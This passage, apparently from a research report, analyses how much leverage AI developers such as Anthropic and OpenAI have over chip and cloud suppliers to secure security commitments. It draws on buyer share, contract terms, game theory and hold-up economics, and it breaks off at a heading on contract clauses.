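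Anthropic's draft valued its deals with six partners at $518 billion. The amendment of November 2 raised the total to $895.4 billion, excluding another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported a total of $900.9 billion by November 10. Only the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 30, 2027 can fairly be compared with a year of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. Its payments to suppliers that year would therefore take up roughly all of its revenue at the current rate, so it has to keep growing to pay for anything else.

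Anthropic's reverse ratios are not public. The company manages its computing as a single pool and does not say how much comes from each supplier or type of chip. The yearly averages in the table are a crude substitute. They add up to about $103 billion, of which SpaceX accounts for 36%, Broadcom 31%, Google 15%, Amazon 11% and Microsoft 7%. These are shares of future spending under five contracts, and a dollar buys more computing from some suppliers than from others.

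Nearly half of the spending in these contracts depends on Google's chip designs, because the Broadcom leases are for Google's TPU chips. That is three times the share that goes to Google directly. Spending is also a poor measure of how important the work is. When Anthropic signed its Amazon deal in April 2026, it called Amazon's cloud its primary provider for "mission-critical workloads", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

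### Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia

Oracle had a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*. Oracle announced only the total, so outsiders have to estimate OpenAI's share. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That would be about 45% of the August 2026 backlog, but the two figures are a year apart, and Oracle has since earned some of the money and given up the Abilene expansion with OpenAI. The estimate therefore shows little more than that OpenAI is a very large customer.

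Oracle expects about half of its backlog to become revenue within 36 months. That is around $110 billion a year on average, more than the roughly $90 billion in total revenue it forecasts for its current financial year. Customers with large AI contracts will therefore probably matter much more to Oracle in 2029 than their present share of its revenue suggests.

Oracle's chip deliveries provide a second estimate of OpenAI's share. 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of Oracle's September 2026 call with investors, reports that Oracle delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers in the quarter to August. About 131,000 of them were at Abilene, the campus that OpenAI uses. If all of Abilene's new chips were for OpenAI, it received up to 44% of what Oracle delivered. This estimate covers only one quarter's deliveries, and OpenAI's share of all Oracle's running chips could be quite different.

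Capacity figures avoid some accounting problems, but outsiders often know only one of the two numbers needed to calculate a share. Anthropic arranged in May 2026 to use more than 300 megawatts at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* (2026). To calculate Anthropic's share of SpaceX's capacity, an analyst would also need to know how much power SpaceX's machines use in total. Older chips also do less work per megawatt than newer ones, so a share of power may differ from a share of computing capacity.

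Neoclouds tend to have fewer customers than hyperscalers, so a single customer can be far more important to them. Before going public in March 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. CoreWeave has since signed other large customers, so that percentage may have changed a great deal. Its contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in an April 2026 press release, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in the documents CoreWeave had filed with the US securities regulator by mid-July.

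Companies often withhold their customers' names. US accounting rules let them report that one customer provides a tenth or more of their sales without naming it. Broadcom named Anthropic when it announced a financing arrangement for chips, but then called Anthropic "a customer" in the official filing. Analysts can sometimes identify a customer by matching two such documents, but only if the company has used the name somewhere.

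Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers provided 39% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Knowing their names would reveal little about AI developers, because Nvidia's direct customers include manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell the servers to others. A developer that uses many Nvidia chips may therefore never be a direct customer.

### The case for buyer share

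People who judge leverage by buyer share assume, usually without saying so, that a supplier knows losing a large customer would hurt it, and so will accept that customer's requirements rather than risk the loss.

A supplier loses less when a developer leaves if other customers are waiting for the chips, so the developer's share of revenue alone doesn't determine the loss. In a hypothetical case, a neocloud earns $1 billion a year, including $400 million (40%) from one developer. If the developer leaves and the neocloud can rent out only half of the chips that developer used, at 80% of the old price, it recovers $160 million and is $240 million a year worse off. If it can rent out all of them for 20% more than the old price, it gains $80 million a year.

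The second case is plausible. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that every AI chip whose contract expired in the quarter to August 2026 had been rented to the same customer or a new one at a price 20% higher, although most were at least four years old. Almost 98% of Oracle's AI chips were in use. Magouyrk had a strong incentive to make demand sound high, and Oracle would almost certainly take longer to find a new tenant for a site the size of Abilene than for a few thousand old chips. Still, while chips are this scarce, a buyer's share probably overstates what a supplier would lose if that buyer left.

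In October 2026 a group of banks and investors agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom must make up part of the shortfall, which could cost it about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies can use them. Broadcom therefore has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic solvent. This gives Anthropic some influence when it asks for help with a cash problem, but less when it asks Broadcom to adopt a security practice, such as a way of testing chips, because it can't plausibly threaten to go bankrupt over such a request.

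Buyer share can also understate what a supplier stands to lose, because Amazon and Google gain from Anthropic as investors and resellers too. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly from the rising value of its Anthropic shares. None of this counts toward Anthropic's share of Amazon's cloud revenue. But Anthropic also depends on the three hyperscalers, since sales through them grew from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026.

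A supplier probably knows how much it depends on a customer, since every cloud company can see what its customers pay. For the customer to have influence, the supplier must also believe that the customer might leave, or place its next order elsewhere, because of the particular requirement in question. A supplier may also respond to its dependence on one customer by finding others. When investors asked about OpenAI's 45% share of Microsoft's backlog, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, pointed to the other 55%, which came from a wide range of customers and had grown by 28%.

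The final step, from knowing to complying, is the weakest. A supplier that thinks only about money will accept a requirement if

cost of the requirement < chance that refusing drives the customer away × loss if the customer leaves.

Suppose the neocloud in the example would lose $240 million if the developer left, and sees a 5% chance that refusing a request would make it leave. The neocloud would then spend up to $12 million a year to keep the developer. It would agree to faster patching at $10 million, but not to a separate guarded building at $50 million. If the chance were 25%, the limit would be $60 million and it would agree to both. Buyer share affects only the size of the loss, so a 40% share is consistent with either outcome. A customer with a 3% share may also get what it wants if the request is cheap enough.

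Large commitments can also be read as a sign of the buyer's weakness. On this reading, Anthropic agreed to pay so much for so long because it needed the chips more than the sellers needed its business. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), which uses the figures in Anthropic's September draft, says that suppliers demand long commitments in exchange for access and that Anthropic had to pay roughly 80% of the total whether or not it used the machines. Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, told the magazine that infrastructure companies were "the biggest guaranteed winners."

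Microsoft's allocation of scarce AI chips in early 2026 fits that view. The company said it supplied its own products first, then its research teams, and only then Azure customers. Paying more did not move a customer ahead of Microsoft's own teams, though OpenAI may have had a separate arrangement.

The Observer's argument is persuasive about Anthropic's position after signing but less so about the negotiations, since a supplier that wants $110 billion over ten years might well accept some security clauses to get it. Outsiders can't check this because the security terms are mostly secret. Neither side offers evidence of how suppliers responded to customers' requests, and the best evidence of that comes from other industries.

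### How share fades up the supply chain

A developer's requirements often concern companies that it does not pay directly. An invented example shows what happens to its share. A developer provides 40% of a neocloud's revenue, and the neocloud provides 5% of a chip maker's. The developer's indirect share of the chip maker is

40% × 5% = 2%.

Indirect shares through different suppliers add up. If the same developer also provides 10% of the revenue of a hyperscaler that accounts for 20% of the chip maker's sales, its share of the chip maker's sales rises by 2 percentage points to 4%. If the chip maker provides 15% of the revenue of the factory that manufactures its chips, the developer's share of the factory's revenue is 4% × 15%, or 0.6%, so a customer that is vital to its neocloud can still account for very little of the factory's revenue.

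The multiplication assumes that what a company buys for each customer is proportional to what that customer pays, which can be badly wrong in a given year. If the neocloud bought nearly all of this year's chips for the developer, the developer's share of the chip maker's sales is closer to 5% than 2%, and the chip maker may know this.

Even an accurate indirect share is a poor measure of leverage, because the neocloud would have to pass the developer's request on and may not want to. A neocloud waiting for a scarce new chip has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the chip maker, and pressing the chip maker over how it checks for tampering wouldn't help. The factory that makes the chips has even less need to agree to such a request. Anthropic told investors that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

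A developer can deal directly with chip companies. Anthropic has agreed to buy AMD hardware that it expects to cost more than $20 billion, and it leases its Broadcom equipment without a cloud company in between. These contracts give it a direct share of the chip companies' sales and a contact at each company. A developer can also account for a much larger share of one product's sales than of the supplier's total revenue. A customer that provides 2% of a chip maker's revenue but buys most of one specialized chip has a fair chance of influencing how the company designs and tests that chip.

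### Counting ties between companies

When money figures are secret, researchers can still record who deals with whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, starting from 36 companies and institutes that provide AI models. They searched the web for news of each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organizations from more than 13,000 documents, along with its type, its direction and whether it was only a proposal. After they merged duplicate names and removed rarely mentioned organizations, the network had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties.

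The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen entries by hand. Forty-five were right in every respect they checked, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four, for instance because the page had disappeared. The entries therefore seem to be a fairly reliable record of what the documents reported.

Reports of the same type of relationship, in the same direction, between the same two organizations count as one tie per month. If journalists write about the relationship again the next month, it counts as another tie. Cen and colleagues found Microsoft and OpenAI linked in all 48 months of the period. Google has the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the ties between companies.

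These counts do not measure a buyer's share of a supplier's business or its leverage over the supplier, because a $110 billion contract and a small trial can each add one tie in a month. The counts also depend on publicity. The search began with model providers and used English-language pages, so it is much less likely to find a chip factory's contracts with its own suppliers than a partnership that OpenAI has announced. About 80% of ties are supported by only one document.

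The number of ties an organization has can be a poor measure of how much others depend on it. TSMC isn't among the 15 organizations with the most ties, although few companies in the industry would be harder to replace. It comes first on another of the paper's measures, which ranks organizations by how far upstream they are among suppliers of goods and services. That measure reflects TSMC's importance better, but it still describes a position in a network. Crusoe, Abilene's builder, also ranks near the top, even though its customers could replace it much more easily than they could replace TSMC.

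Cen and colleagues also applied the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squares of all companies' shares. The result for computing and hardware was 0.054, the same as if about 18 companies had equal shares, although that part of the network includes 740. They used each company's share of ties, whereas competition authorities normally use shares of sales, and they note that concentration would probably be higher if they had weighted companies by revenue.

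The map is more useful for finding the companies between a developer and a distant supplier. To estimate Anthropic's indirect share of Nvidia's sales, for example, a researcher could use it to list the cloud companies that buy from Nvidia and rent to Anthropic, then search their filings for the amounts.

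## Length of the relationship and the ability to leave it

A developer that provides 40% of a supplier's revenue gains leverage from that share only if it can move some of the business elsewhere. Its contract may forbid that, moving may cost too much, or no other supplier may have spare capacity. Outsiders can rarely see these constraints, so they often look at how long two companies have worked together and assume that long-standing partners influence each other. The length of a relationship is easy to look up, but people use the term for three different quantities.

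### Years together, years left and renewals

Years worked together run from the first deal to today, and years left run from today to the end of the contract. The number of renewals is how many times the two companies have agreed on new terms since the first deal. In December 2026, three of the largest relationships in AI compared as follows.

| Relationship | Years worked together | Time left | Renewals and rewrites |
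|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 7 | Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 | At least two, in October 2025 and April 2026 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | 3 | More than 9 years, to April 2036 | At least two, including a large deal in April 2026 |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | 7 months | Into 2029 on paper, but either company can leave in spring 2027 | Several amendments between May and October 2026 |

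Of the three relationships, OpenAI's with Microsoft has lasted the longest, and Anthropic's with Amazon is set to continue the longest. Anthropic and SpaceX have changed their terms remarkably often for such a new relationship. Any of the three could rank first, depending on the measure used.

A long relationship mostly gives a developer knowledge. After seven years, it knows how its cloud company behaves during an outage and which manager can get a patch installed quickly. This helps it ask the right person, but doesn't give that person a reason to agree. The supplier can count on the developer's money until the contract ends, but the developer can leave at renewal, so a supplier has more reason to help when a renewal is near. The date of the next renewal is therefore probably more informative than the number of past renewals.

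Long relationships also look better than they are, because companies tend to end bad ones early. Many of the suppliers that remain may therefore be attentive, even if they did not become more so over time. Some customers in long relationships, however, would have left years ago if they could.

### Why a long future might make suppliers cooperate

The main argument that length builds leverage comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do. Suppose a cloud company has promised a developer to fix serious flaws within 14 days. Each quarter its managers either do the work or skip it and save money. If they skip it, the developer finds out by the next quarter and treats the company worse from then on, for example by sending new orders elsewhere. The company does better by keeping its promise if

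δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

- **T**, the temptation, is the company's profit from the developer in a quarter when it skips the work and the developer doesn't know yet.
- **R**, the reward, is its quarterly profit while it keeps the promise.
- **P**, the punishment, is its quarterly profit once the developer has stopped trusting it.
- **δ** (delta) is the value today of a dollar of next quarter's profit, between 0 and 1. It is lower if the managers are impatient or if the relationship may end before next quarter.

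The condition follows from adding up all future profits. Keeping the promise forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings in T once and P in every later quarter, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). The formula comes from requiring the first sum to be at least as large as the second and rearranging.

Suppose the company earns $10 million a quarter from the developer if it does the work, $14 million if it skips the work, and $4 million once trust is lost. Then δ must be at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 4), or 0.4. Most companies value a dollar next quarter at about 97 cents. If the managers also see a 10% chance each quarter that the relationship will end, δ is still about 0.87, far above the required 0.4.

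The formula includes only the future of the relationship, though its past length may help the managers guess how long it will last. A known end date weakens the incentive to do the work, because the company loses nothing by skipping it in the last quarter of a contract that nobody will renew.

The result also depends on how soon the developer finds out that the company has cheated. If the developer checks once a year, the company can gain from cheating for four quarters before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.4, so δ must be at least 0.80. If the developer never finds out, no value of δ is high enough. A developer can check some patches from outside, but it can't see whether a technician left a door open, so repeated dealing probably improves patching much more than it improves physical security.

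In AI, P is the number most likely to mislead. If the supplier can rent most of the machines to someone else, P might be $9 million, and δ must then be at least 0.8. If other customers would pay as much as the developer does, P equals R and the argument fails. P is also high when the developer has promised to keep paying whatever happens. A ten-year take-or-pay contract gives the two companies a long future together, but it takes away much of the developer's power to punish a supplier that breaks its word. The developer may therefore have less leverage when such a contract has more years left.

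### Why a long relationship might trap the developer

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson described a "fundamental transformation" in the relationship between a customer and its supplier. Before signing a contract, the customer can choose among many suppliers. It then invests in things that are useful only with the supplier it chose, and the other suppliers are no longer real competitors. The chosen supplier can refuse requests or raise prices until the customer would rather write off its investment and leave, a problem economists call hold-up.

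AI developers make many such investments. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the OpenAI–Microsoft and Anthropic–Amazon deals, points out that engineers tune a model's design, the training software and the chips to work together. Moving the model to another kind of chip takes a lot of engineering and may make it slower. The problem is smaller for a finished model that only answers questions. The firm argues that companies can't remove a technical dependence by renegotiating a contract.

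Suppose a developer spends $300 million adapting its software to one supplier's chips, and a rival supplier charges the same for equivalent machines. Before the developer spends the money, a supplier that refuses a safety requirement may lose the order. Afterwards, switching to the rival would mean spending roughly $300 million again, so the supplier can refuse any requirement worth less than that to the developer without losing its business. If the developer's engineers keep adapting the software every year, the cost of leaving grows with the length of the relationship.

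Some of these investments are in security. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers adapt their security processes and staff skills to one provider, along with their data and workflows. A developer that has spent three years fitting its access controls to Amazon's cloud would have to rebuild them if it moved to a provider it knows less well, and its weights might be less safe during the move. The developer could then have a security reason to stay with a supplier even if it is dissatisfied with that supplier's security.

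Suppliers can also lose money if the relationship ends. A cloud company may design a building's cooling for one customer's machines, or fill it with chips that few other customers can use. Williamson thought that a relationship could be steadier when both companies would lose from a break, because each holds something like a hostage. The developer's leverage then depends on which company would lose more, and the length of the relationship doesn't measure that.

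Fear of hold-up also affects how long contracts are. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Paul Joskow found that contracts between American coal suppliers and power companies were longer where the two companies had invested more in facilities that suited only each other, such as a power plant built beside a mine. If AI companies behave similarly, Anthropic's ten-year deal with Amazon may mainly reflect how much both feared ending up with useless investments. A long contract would then be a sign of dependence, probably on both sides.

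The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A supplier that wants to keep a customer has good reason to grant requests that are easy to meet, if the customer can check that it has met them. But a customer that can't leave has little leverage when a request is burdensome. A developer could easily experience both with the same cloud company.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence increases with how much a party wants what the other provides, and decreases with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. To judge a developer's power over a cloud company, an analyst should therefore study the cloud company's alternatives before the developer's assets and contracts.

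Companies usually depend on each other, and Emerson considered how much each side depends on the other, not only the difference. Two companies that would each lose $5 billion if they split are as evenly matched as two that would each lose $5 million. But each company in the first pair has a great deal of power over its partner, and neither is likely to risk a split over a small request. Anthropic and Amazon seem to be in this position.

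Emerson listed four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can want less, find another source, join others in its position so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go, or give the stronger party more of something it values, such as status. A developer might correspondingly train models that need less computing, rent from a second cloud, agree on a common security standard with other developers, or let its supplier advertise that it runs a famous model.

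Under this theory, power exists even when nobody uses it, so the absence of public disputes between AI developers and their cloud companies is no evidence of who would win one.

### What a threat to leave would cost a supplier

An invented example shows how a large customer can have very little to threaten with. A supplier earns $10 billion a year, 40% of it from one developer. The developer pays $4 billion, but 80% of this is take-or-pay, so it can withdraw only $0.8 billion. At a profit margin of 30%, that business earns the supplier $240 million a year. If the supplier recovers 90% of this profit by reselling the capacity, the developer's departure costs it $24 million:

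$10 billion × 40% × 20% × 30% × 10% = $24 million.

The 20% is the part of the bill outside the take-or-pay terms, and the 10% is the part of the profit that the supplier can't recover. A supplier that cares only about money will refuse a safety requirement that costs $50 million a year, even if it is certain the developer will leave over it.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

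| Number | Starting value | Supplier's loss after a 10-point change in the developer's favor | Value at which the loss reaches $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of revenue | 40% | $30 million | 83% |
| Profit margin | 30% | $32 million | 63% |
| Take-or-pay part of the bill | 80% | $36 million | 58% |
| Profit recovered by reselling | 90% | $48 million | 79% |

Buyer share has the smallest effect of the four, although outsiders quote it most often. A developer that doubled its share to 80% would still fall just short. The resale figure has the largest effect because only 10% of the profit is at risk, so lowering the figure by 10 points doubles the amount at risk. The effects of changes also multiply. With half the bill under take-or-pay terms and 70% of the profit recovered, the loss would be $180 million, and the supplier would agree to the requirement at once.

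The 90% in the resale figure refers to profit. If the supplier instead finds a new customer for all the machines at a price 10% lower, its revenue falls from $800 million to $720 million while its costs stay at $560 million. Its profit falls by $80 million, so it should accept the requirement. To lose only $24 million, it would have to find a customer at 97% of the old price. An error of a few percent in estimating the resale price can therefore reverse the answer, and outsiders rarely know the price that precisely.

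The time period also matters. If the guarded building is a one-time expense of $50 million, and the supplier would otherwise lose $24 million a year for three years, the supplier would lose $72 million in total, so it should build.

So far the example assumes that the developer would leave. Suppose other suppliers charge 10% more for the same machines and the move takes $100 million of engineering work. Leaving would then cost the developer $180 million in the first year and the supplier only $24 million, so the supplier's managers would be right to doubt the threat.

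The developer could offer money instead. The supplier wants at least $26 million more than the threat is worth, which is 0.65% of the developer's yearly bill. In cases like this, leverage mostly determines who pays for a safety requirement, and a rich developer can get much of what it wants without leverage. However, it makes little sense for the developer to pay for something it can't check.

### Anthropic's fixed commitments

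Under its largest contracts, Anthropic can withdraw even less of its spending than the developer in the example. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, and its Amazon agreement has similar terms, according to CNA. It can cancel its Microsoft commitment only if Microsoft seriously breaches the agreement and fails to correct the breach. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom equipment leases unless the other defaults.

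Anthropic can therefore withdraw almost none of the minimum spending in its Google and Amazon deals. If it moved a tenth of its Amazon work to another cloud, Amazon would still collect the same amount. Anthropic could still withhold its next order and any spending above the minimum. Its minimum commitment to Google grew by about $10 billion between the confidential draft of its prospectus and early November 2026, so it was apparently still adding to the deal. Each addition was a chance to ask for something in return, but whether Anthropic asked for better security is not public.

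*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is less firm, because a company can end the arrangement or because it depends on conditions that have not yet been met. Not all of this gives Anthropic a credible threat to leave, because some of the conditions are for the supplier to meet, such as finding financing or a building. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on its site. Anthropic can't offer to continue that deal in exchange for stricter access controls, because the outcome depends on Lambda and its landlord.

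Small cloud companies probably have a further reason to insist on fixed payments. Many borrow to buy their chips, and their lenders want to know that customers will pay for years. A lender might therefore forbid flexible terms that the company would gladly offer to win a customer. The debt also makes these companies more dependent on their largest customer than is apparent from their profits, since losing that customer could leave them unable to repay their loans.

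If neither side can cancel a fixed contract, the developer can press its supplier by complaining, escalating and publishing criticism, with little fear of losing its machines. However, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that outside companies might curtail its computing, change the price or end its access.

### Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the large exception to these fixed commitments, and its terms have changed several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 added an initial three-month period before either company could give 90 days' notice to leave. Anthropic's October filing moved the earliest date for notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The monthly payment at full delivery also rose from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion.

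Because the filing names only months, estimates of the earliest possible exit differ. Cape Fear Advisors puts the two dates in early April and at the end of May 2027, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts them in late April and late June. Until then the contracts bind both companies, so Anthropic can't threaten to leave and SpaceX can't withdraw the machines on short notice.

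By the usual proxies, Anthropic should have more leverage over SpaceX than over any other big supplier. An unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. After March 2027, Anthropic will be free to withdraw all of its business. With fees of $3.1 billion a month, a safety requirement that cost SpaceX $50 million would equal about half a day's fees. If SpaceX expected that refusing the requirement would leave the machines empty for even a week, it should agree to it.

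In a letter of June 1, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers, given the shortage, or use it for its own models. It had a motive to say so, because US rules require a company to publish a contract on which its business substantially depends, and SpaceX was explaining why it had not published this one. But the claim is plausible, because SpaceX does have another large customer. Google agreed in June to pay it $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That is roughly $8,400 per chip, against about $3,800 per chip under Anthropic's June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, so the comparison doesn't prove that another customer would pay more for Anthropic's machines, but it suggests that there is other demand for SpaceX's capacity.

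SpaceX might find it harder to use the machines itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect that data center to its others. Those problems would not necessarily affect a customer that uses the site on its own, as Anthropic first did. Size is probably a greater obstacle to replacing Anthropic. Its bill at full delivery is more than three times Google's, and few companies could take over all that capacity at once.

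SpaceX also has the right to leave. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's," according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. Musk added that SpaceX might need the machines back if computing became very scarce, but would give Anthropic a reasonable way out. Under the terms the two companies have published, SpaceX would take the machines back by giving 90 days' notice, the same notice Anthropic can give to leave. Musk also described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by the notice period, while SpaceX's prospectus gave the initial period as three months.

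In the first half of 2027, SpaceX would probably do more damage by leaving than Anthropic would. Anthropic expects its first gigawatt of AMD machines in the first half of the year and a further 401 megawatts from the data center company TeraWulf only late in the year. It expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in less firm commitments after September 2027, which suggests that most of the capacity they cover will also arrive later. If SpaceX gave notice in March, Anthropic might have to slow its research or turn customers away while it waited for the new capacity. By 2028, Anthropic could do more damage by leaving than SpaceX would.

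Anthropic has a financial reason to leave its short-term computing deals eventually. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of computing under such deals, and it told investors that this cost significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. It did not name the supplier. Anthropic plans to replace this kind of computing as its long-term capacity arrives, and Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic will replace the SpaceX deal first.

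That prospect would weaken Anthropic's influence, although it makes the threat to leave easy to believe. A threat changes a supplier's conduct only if good conduct would make the customer stay. If SpaceX's managers think that Anthropic will leave in 2027 whatever they do, they have no reason to spend $50 million to please it. In the repeated game, this expectation of an early end lowers δ. According to an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts that circulated in November, the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. Infobae found no report that either company had given notice.

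### How OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their partnership

OpenAI has the longest record of any AI developer of bargaining with a cloud company. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, when OpenAI was a research lab that needed money and machines, and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, Microsoft traded its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services.

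The October terms still restricted where OpenAI could sell. According to Microsoft (2025), products that OpenAI developed with other companies and offered through an API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, could run only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Other products could run on any cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI reached a $50 billion agreement with Amazon, and in March Microsoft reportedly considered legal action (Windows Central, *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*). OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a leaked memo that the partnership with Microsoft had been foundational but had limited OpenAI's ability to reach business customers.

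OpenAI and Microsoft published new terms on April 27. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, but Microsoft remains its main cloud partner and normally gets new products first. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models through 2032, though OpenAI may also license them to other companies. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.

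Amazon's offer, more than the length of the partnership, seems to explain why OpenAI obtained terms from Microsoft in their seventh year together that it could hardly have demanded in the first. OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon set off the negotiations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI had become valuable enough for a rival cloud to want it badly, and it was willing to sign with that rival before its dispute with Microsoft was over. If Amazon had made such an offer in the third year of the partnership, OpenAI might have won the same freedom then.

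Microsoft also depended on OpenAI far more than it had in 2019. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. OpenAI won better terms six months after promising $250 billion in purchases, so a large fixed commitment does not remove all of a developer's influence.

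The rewritten deal is still weak evidence about safety requirements. Microsoft received benefits in return. It no longer pays OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, and its license no longer depends on whether OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it gains when OpenAI sells more through Amazon. Letting OpenAI's inspectors into its data centers would bring Microsoft no such benefit. The published terms concern sales, licenses and money, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used its stronger position to ask for better protection of its model weights.

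### Whether several kinds of chip make leaving credible

Hold-up is worst for a developer whose software runs on only one kind of chip. Anthropic uses four: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It has written its own software to distribute work among them, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This must make it easier to switch suppliers if one refused an important request, because Anthropic's engineers have already adapted Claude to each kind of chip and would not have to start from nothing.

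Being able to use several kinds of chip makes it technically possible for a developer to leave a supplier, but leaving is unattractive while computing is scarce because the developer would still need somewhere to move to. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic told investors its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. A developer that rents equally from four suppliers and uses every machine would lose a quarter of its computing if it left one, however well its software runs on the other three. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing. If it left a supplier, it could protect its sales for a while by cutting research, which uses most of its machines, but it would then risk falling behind its competitors.

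Being able to use different chips helps more when a developer places new orders. A company that can run its next model on any of four chips can ask all four suppliers for a security measure and favor the ones that agree. This works best with a supplier that badly wants the order. AMD, which is trying to win customers from Nvidia, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as part of their deal. A company that will invest in its customer to get an order might also accept an extra test for tampering, though nobody has reported that Anthropic asked for one. Nvidia has many more buyers waiting, so it has much less need to agree.

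Anthropic also tries to delay the choice of chip. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings while Anthropic leases the chips separately. It secures the buildings early and commits to chips later, when it knows better what it needs. In the meantime, several chip suppliers can compete for a building that already has power, which gives Anthropic a much stronger position to make demands. The advantage ends when Anthropic signs a lease it can't cancel.

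Even a developer that can't spare any machines may be able to swap work between suppliers. If one cloud company refuses to tighten its access controls, the developer can keep its newest model off that company's machines and use them for less sensitive research. This puts little pressure on the company, which earns as much as before, but it leaves less of value for a thief to steal from its data center.

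Having several suppliers also makes a model's weights harder to protect. Each additional cloud that serves the model needs a copy of the weights, and each has its own technicians, locks and cameras. A developer that rents from five companies so that it can leave any one of them must persuade all five to protect the weights, because a thief needs to get past only the least secure.

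## Contract rights, ownership and technical control

A developer that can't practically leave a supplier may still have rights under its contract. Contracts are valuable partly because they preserve leverage that the developer had only briefly. For example, a neocloud that badly wants an order in March may promise to fix serious flaws within 14 days. It is still bound by that promise in December, when other customers are waiting for its chips.

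To enforce the promise, the developer must be able to learn of a breach, prove it, and obtain a remedy that costs the neocloud more than keeping the promise would. Banking offers the best public model of such terms because bank regulators publish what banks must obtain from their technology suppliers.

### Six clauses and the evidence they need

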